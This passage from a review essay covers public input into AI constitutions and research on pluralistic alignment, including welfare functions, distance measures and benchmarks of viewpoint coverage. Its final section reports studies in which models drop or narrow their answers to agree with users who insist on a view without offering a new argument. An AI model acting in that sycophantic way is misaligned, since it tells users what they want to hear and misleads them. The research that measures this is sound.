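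The average across all 58 principles was only 46%. The model did best on specific principles about what to avoid, such as aggression (63%) or giving medical advice (62%), and worst on abstract ones, such as universal equality rights (29%) and ethical sensitivity (23%). Before training, however, when Kyrychenko and colleagues used single principles to choose between existing responses, positively worded ones had 27% higher odds of matching people's choices. The wording that best captures what people want may therefore be harder for a model to learn.

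This matters for the Public constitution, because over half of its principles are positively worded and many are abstract. The model in *C3AI* followed the principle on unsupported assumptions about the user (60%) and those on non-Western cultures (56% to 58%) fairly well, but all of these are missing from the public's version. The evidence is limited, since Kyrychenko and colleagues used one small model, a simplified training method and prompts about harmful requests, and did not train on the Public constitution. Still, it suggests that a group hoping to change a default should ask for something concrete, such as "don't assume the user's partner is of the opposite sex", rather than for equality.

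### Who took part and who decided

The sample was less representative than it first appears, because participants had to report both that they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and that they had read news about it. In pilots without this filter, many submissions were off-topic or incoherent. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not distort the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of a product is a much weaker requirement, and people who never discuss AI may still have to deal with it.

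The survey company's tools could not track race. Huang and colleagues also chose not to break down the votes by the characteristics they had, partly for privacy and partly to avoid claiming that participants "spoke for" any demographic group. Those reasons are reasonable, but readers cannot tell whether a principle passed despite objections from, for example, most low-income participants. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such an analysis could greatly help to represent marginalised voices.

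Anthropic considered recruiting through groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning, but settled on a representative sample as a manageable first step. In a representative sample, a group that makes up 3% of the population gets 3% of the votes, so it has little power to challenge a norm that suits most other people. Recruiting from affected groups would have given them more influence, but the result could not have been called the public's view.

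Others object that the organisers kept control, since they chose the population, wrote the first statements, moderated the rest, set the cut-off and reworded the winning statements. Participants voted on general principles without seeing how a model would apply them, and people who agree that a chatbot should be unbiased may disagree about how it should then answer a question about marriage. The researchers did not ask participants how to settle conflicts between principles and left that to the model. Huang and colleagues themselves cite a distinction that Abeba Birhane and colleagues drew in 2022 between including people in an AI system and letting them participate in shaping it.

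The researchers published their data, code and a long list of their own judgement calls. Two or three people independently split and merged statements before agreeing on a result. The researchers also cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people who disagree about principles may still accept the outcome of a fair procedure, and their procedure gave every participant an equal chance to propose and vote. This is a good answer to the complaint that developers alone choose a model's values, but it doesn't address the later step, in which Anthropic alone decided whether the public's rules would apply to any model that people use.

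### Recording the minority's position

A more recent proposal, *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026), would keep minority positions in the constitutions of national, publicly backed language models, with Denmark as the example. Each provision would be labelled settled, underdetermined or contested. A provision is settled if deliberation produces agreement, and underdetermined if the drafters deliberately leave it open, for instance because different countries' laws conflict. It is contested if informed people still disagree about values and the disagreement follows social position. For a contested provision, the constitution would include the main text and one or more minority versions with equal standing, along with who proposed each and why.

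The same body would draft both the majority and minority versions, since the minority's text might otherwise be worse written. Beltoft and colleagues argue that a record of dissent gives later revisions a starting point and can expose capture, because anyone can see if one community's position is in the minority in version after version. Under such a system, the statement about marginalised communities might have survived as a minority version. But its supporters would first have had to show that the disagreement came from a particular community, and the 2023 experiment did not analyse the demographic data that could show this.

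Beltoft and colleagues tested their process only in a simulation, in which 1,000 citizens proposed and challenged provisions and a committee of 50 decided on them. Half of the committee were developers and half were citizens drawn at random. The process reliably kept harmful provisions to a tenth or less of the constitution until more than 55% of citizens were trying to insert them. Giving developers 75% of the seats made the process almost immune to such attacks but reduced citizens' power. The simulation assumed that all developers act in good faith, which critics of company control doubt. It also could not test whether a committee would listen to citizens, and Beltoft and colleagues admit that "participation washing", in which organisers collect opinions and ignore them, is hard to prevent by design.

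### What developers have adopted

The 2023 experiment had one documented effect on a product. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, released with its March 2024 models, reports that the company used the public process to add a principle to Claude's constitution about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. It also reports that the principle lowered stereotype bias. Most of the other principles stayed as Anthropic had published them in May 2023. The addition is a gain for a group that the company's own list had overlooked, but it is one principle out of 75.

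In January 2026, Anthropic released a much longer constitution, which it expects to evolve, according to Fortune (2026). Suzanne Nossel, a member of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, complains that the constitution is about "vibes, not rights" (*Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*). The blogger Doug Belshaw objects that Anthropic chose which experts to consult and gave affected communities no power over the decisions. Anthropic has since said it wants to learn from philosophers, clergy, lawyers and civic leaders about documents like the constitution, which would give them a consulting role but no vote.

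*Collective alignment* (2025) describes OpenAI's own exercise that year on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible responses to a series of prompts and explained their choices. Unlike participants in the Anthropic experiment, they could judge concrete behaviour. OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

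Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content. Participants had to read English, about a third lived in the United States, and OpenAI did not check the final proposals with them. OpenAI also focused on preferences shared across the participants, so the process was poorly suited to finding norms that bother only a few people.

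CIP has moved towards letting communities write rules for themselves. It hoped from the start that groups would train models suited to their own culture and needs, and collect-intel's *Open-Source Collective Constitutional AI (OSCCAI)* is a free tool that lets a community draft a constitution and create a model based on it. A group that is 3% of the country could then cast all the votes on its own constitution. But training a model this way is difficult, and Anthropic doubted that its own team could have done it without close help from the method's inventors.

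A community's own model also doesn't help its members when they use the same models as everyone else. OpenAI acknowledges that on some questions "no single default will satisfy everyone" and suggests that future work could define several defaults, each reflecting a different perspective.

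## Can a model represent many norms instead of one?

PALMS and Collective Constitutional AI both give every user the same set of norms. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) proposes designing models to represent several sets at once, an approach it calls pluralistic alignment. They object that RLHF fits a model to the average preference and treats disagreement between people as noise. They define three ways for a model to be pluralistic and three kinds of benchmarks (standard tests) for measuring pluralism.

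### Three kinds of pluralism

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, political science's term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it. The window for a question is the set of all its reasonable answers, and an Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole set. For example, it might answer "What is a family?" by saying that some people mean a married couple and their children, some mean any people who live together and care for each other, and some mean relatives by blood or adoption.

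Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a perspective that someone has specified, such as a culture, a philosophy or a value. If a user asks what a family is according to Catholic teaching, the answer should follow that teaching.

Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population gives it. If 70% of Americans defined a family as a married man and woman with children, the model would give that definition in 70% of its replies when asked what a family is. This is like choosing definitions in proportion to their probability, except that the shares come from that population instead of whatever text the developer collected.

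Sorensen and colleagues don't expect one model to provide every kind of pluralism in every setting. Distributional pluralism suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but not a company that needs predictable customer service. It can also conflict with Overton pluralism, because a model that gives every view in each answer can't also give each view only as often as it occurs in the population.

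### Benchmarks and the welfare function

Most benchmarks give a model a single score. A multi-objective benchmark reports several, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so that people can see the trade-offs between them. A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether a model can shift between such objectives on request. A jury-pluralistic benchmark scores each answer for every member of a chosen group, then combines the scores with an explicit formula called a welfare function.

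For *n* jurors whose ratings of an answer are *j*₁ to *j*ₙ, the roadmap gives a family of formulas with one adjustable number, α:

w(α) = [(*j*₁^(1−α) + … + *j*ₙ^(1−α)) / *n*]^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0, this is the ordinary average. When α is 1, the roadmap uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the ratings together and takes the *n*th root. As α grows without limit, the result approaches the lowest rating, so only the worst-off juror counts.

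Suppose three jurors rate two answers to the question about families. Answer A describes a married man and woman with children. Two jurors like it, and the third, who grew up with two mothers, does not. Answer B describes several kinds of family, and all three find it acceptable.

| | Juror ratings | Average | Geometric mean | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.1 |
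| Answer B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.5 |

A has the higher average, but B has the higher geometric mean and is also the answer the worst-off rule selects. The geometric mean resembles group-aware consensus in that one low rating pulls down the whole product, but that rating has less effect as the jury grows. If 98 of 100 jurors rate the answers as the first two did, and the other two rate them as the third did, A's geometric mean is 0.86 and B's is 0.60. The worst-off rule still selects B, but under that rule a single juror who hates any mention of same-sex parents could also reverse the result.

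Developers can also change who is on the jury. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that an online community could train its moderation system on a jury that includes the users who face the most harassment. They acknowledge that estimating each juror's ratings may take a lot of data, that people may use the same scale differently, and that some philosophers deny that values can be traded off against each other.

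### Does training narrow a model's answers?

Sorensen and colleagues suspected that teaching a model how to behave makes it less distributionally pluralistic. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting each continuation about as often as it occurs, and later training usually doesn't. The researchers compared base models from the Llama, Gemma and GPT-3 families with versions trained further with fine-tuning or RLHF. The models answered multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys and a 120-question personality test.

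The researchers measured the gap between models and people as a Jensen-Shannon distance. If *P* and *Q* are the shares that people and the model give to each answer, and *M* is the average of the two, then:

distance(*P*, *Q*) = √[½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*)]

To calculate KL(*P*‖*M*), divide each answer's share in *P* by its share in *M*, take the logarithm of the result, and multiply that by the answer's share in *P*. Then add up the products for all the answers. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical. If people split evenly between two answers and a model always gives the same one, the distance is 0.56 with base-2 logarithms and 0.46 with natural logarithms.

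| Model and target | Base model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, Japanese opinion | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B, US opinion | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3, personality test | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The distance between American and Japanese respondents was 0.26, so even the base models were further from either public than the two publics were from each other. GPT-3's result on the personality test was the only exception to the narrowing. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about this result because OpenAI had withdrawn the original models and the researchers could not confirm that the one they tested was a base model.

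All of these models are now obsolete, but *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. Across seven datasets, the instruction-tuned version was further from the target shares than its base model in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was a task about random draws from an urn, which doesn't involve human opinion. On international survey questions, Gemma's divergence (the distance before taking the square root) rose from 0.09 to 0.27. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the strongest commercial models behave.

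Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, interpret the apparent loss of diversity more favourably. They studied open-ended questions and concluded that most of the loss had two causes. Trained models left out irrelevant and unhelpful material, and they combined in one longer response what a base model would spread over several. For example, a base model might give each of three users a different definition of a family, while the trained model gives all three definitions to everyone. Most people excluded by the usual definition would presumably prefer the trained model. A multiple-choice test cannot detect this improvement, because it forces the model to pick one option.

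### Covering the range of reasonable views

Longer answers may still leave out views that people hold. To test this, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 Americans for *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* and gave each three questions from a set of 60 on politics, religion, family and other matters of value. Participants wrote down their own view, voted on other people's statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight models represented their perspective. Software then grouped participants by their votes, much as Polis does. A model counted as covering a group's viewpoint if the group rated its answer at least 4 on average.

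The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, covered between 35% and 41% of viewpoints on average. Only 69% of viewpoints were covered by at least one of the eight models. This suggests that combining several views in one response, as Lake and colleagues describe, still leaves many people out. But the test is strict. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that people who share a view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it, and the models often failed to satisfy even the largest group.

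The researchers also calculated a second score that weights each viewpoint by its number of supporters. They found six viewpoints on gun control. A model that covered only two of them, held by about 61% and 5% of participants, would score 0.33 without weights and 0.66 with them. The unweighted score is much more useful for excluded people, because a model that left out a viewpoint held by 2% of participants would lose only 0.02 under the weighted one.

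Both scores depend on which views count as reasonable. If a view needs 5% support to enter the window, a model can omit a definition of family that only 2% of people hold and still get a perfect score. Lowering the threshold admits that definition but also more views that deny other people's families. A model could then create a false balance by presenting fringe and widely held views as equally accepted. Sorensen and colleagues reply that a model could state how much support or certainty each answer has, though they concede that models do this poorly. They also allow developers to exclude some answers for safety, and argue that a pluralistic response, while never completely neutral, can be fairer than a single answer.

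Aiming for political neutrality might make models cover fewer viewpoints. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with people's ratings of models' political slant from an earlier study. Among the seven models in both studies, those rated more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints (a correlation of −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish a pattern, but a bland centrist answer can easily seem neutral while omitting most of the views people hold.

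The range of views a model will express depends on which company made it. *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) tested which political positions 28 models would express, stay neutral on or refuse to endorse. Gemini models had the widest range, and DeepSeek models tended to be very restrictive. Yet DeepSeek V3 had the highest overall score in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study, so whether a model will argue for a position is a poor guide to whether people feel represented by its answers.

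In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that better engineering cannot settle such choices. He considers alignment a problem of governance, in which institutions must decide whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs. Affected communities, in his view, need ways to contest those decisions. Sorensen and colleagues say they never meant to determine whom a model should represent. They want developers to state and justify their choice, and they accept that measuring pluralism precisely requires defining a window or a population, even though this is difficult.

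Researchers know even less about whether models cover the views found within a minority. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, surveyed 70 works available by mid-October 2026. Of these, 29 met their criteria, which required a work to specify both a kind of pluralism and the real people whose views defined success. Four of the 29 dealt with Overton pluralism, including *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026). All four used a general population, and none tested coverage by country or subgroup. Wu and Bodhwani caution that these counts describe their selection, not the whole field.

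One proposal is to ask several well-sampled groups the same contested question, record which views each group finds relevant or defensible, and score a model separately for each group. This could show whether an answer about families that satisfies Americans in general also satisfies nonbinary Americans. It would still miss omissions that appear only when the prompt doesn't raise the subject, such as the lack of same-sex couples in love stories. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes a method that may be better at finding these, because it compares models' writing with individual people's responses and looks for events and relationships that the models leave out.

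### Matching a population

If 2% of a population holds a view, a distributionally pluralistic model expresses it in 2% of its answers. People who hold the view would see it no more often than anyone else. That is better than never mentioning it, but if a woman with a wife asked for help with a letter about her spouse, the model would still usually assume a husband.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They add that a harmful opinion would appear often if it were common, and suggest excluding unreasonable answers first, as in Overton pluralism. They leave open which population a general product like ChatGPT should match.

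Developers can now train for distributional pluralism directly. *Spectrum Tuning* introduces a method that fine-tunes base models on data from more than 40 sources, many of which record how people differ. Each training example describes a task and then lists several outputs, such as one person's answers to a survey. The model learns to spread its probability over the possible outputs instead of concentrating it on one. The tuned models matched the target shares better than their base models did in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. They generally did worse than ordinary instruction-tuned models on tests of general ability, so a company that adopted the method might get a less capable assistant.

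A model can match the whole population perfectly and still make large errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example in which two groups of equal size choose between options A and B. In one group 80% choose A, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps these two percentages still correctly predicts that 50% of people overall choose A, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

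A model can also score well while leaving out a minority's answer entirely. Suppose 70%, 20% and 10% of a group choose three different answers, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The model has misplaced only a tenth of the total probability, but it predicts that nobody chooses the answer that one person in ten chose. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend reporting results for rare answers and separate groups alongside the overall score.

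### Steering towards a stated perspective

Steering can help an excluded person directly, because a steerable model should stop assuming that a user has a husband once she mentions her wife. But she has to disclose this first, which is the "psychological tax" that Weidinger and colleagues described. Steering doesn't help someone who would rather not disclose it, or a child who doesn't know there is another answer to ask for.

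When users state who they are, the model may respond with a stereotype. Sorensen and colleagues note that broad labels can hide differences among the people they describe, and suggest evaluating combinations of characteristics as well as single ones. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking whether the label moves the model's answers closer to what members of the group said, because a change in the answers alone is not evidence of faithful steering. The test should include questions on which groups agree, because a model that answers these differently for different groups is stereotyping.

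Ordinary instruction tuning can make this kind of adaptation harder. In one set of tests in *Spectrum Tuning*, models predicted what came next from examples, such as a person's earlier answers. Instruction-tuned models were significantly less accurate than their base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in seven.

In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce reliance on one model's idea of each group. They trained small models on text from particular communities and paired them with a large general-purpose model, in a different way for each kind of pluralism. They report improvements across many models and datasets. Poole-Dayan and colleagues object that the tests of Overton pluralism checked for values from a predefined list or compared how pluralistic two answers seemed, so they don't show whether people felt represented.

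The modular design lets a community add its own model without retraining the large one. But the community needs a suitable body of text, which Feng and colleagues admit may be hard to collect. Wu and Bodhwani point out that no method of combining the small models can represent a community that has no model of its own.

Preference data can have the same kind of gap. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that the standard way of collecting preferences cannot teach a model some of the preferences people have. For example, if both responses in a pair assume that parents are a man and a woman, a rater with two mothers can only choose the better-written one. Recruiting more varied raters won't fix this unless the responses vary too. The paper introduces Community Alignment, a dataset designed to let models learn a wider range of preferences.

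### When users push back

A model may start with a pluralistic answer and abandon it during the conversation. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, May 2026) argued that the roadmap's definitions overlook this problem. RLHF trains models to agree with the user, so each user may hear mostly their own view, and the model appears pluralistic only when its answers to many users are compared.

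The researchers wrote 198 two-turn conversations in which a user made a claim involving values and then insisted on it without offering a new argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73% of them, and GPT-4o did so in 81% of a subset of 100. Human coders judged that Claude had a principled reason for only 18% of its changes of position, and GPT-4o for only 11%.

These figures may exaggerate the problem. The user's claim was broadly correct in about a third of the conversations, so moving towards it was sometimes right. The coders also had instructions to count ambiguous changes as giving in. Both models are now well behind the best, and Vishwarupe and colleagues describe the study as an illustration. They also admit that their idea of a principled reason could favour academic styles of argument over those of marginalised or Indigenous communities.

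Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect by another method in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*. They collected about 1,200 Reddit discussions, split the comments into separate claims, and checked how many a model's answer covered. Answers covered fewer claims when the model knew what the user believed. A reviewer objected that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to treat the results as specific to Reddit.

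This tendency to agree can help a woman who tells a model about her wife, because the model is likely to accept what she says. It works against her when another user insists that only a married man and woman can raise children, because the model may include other families in its first answer but leave them out of its second. In the study by Vishwarupe and colleagues, the models handled pressure worst on interpersonal and professional questions, where there was usually no fact to check.
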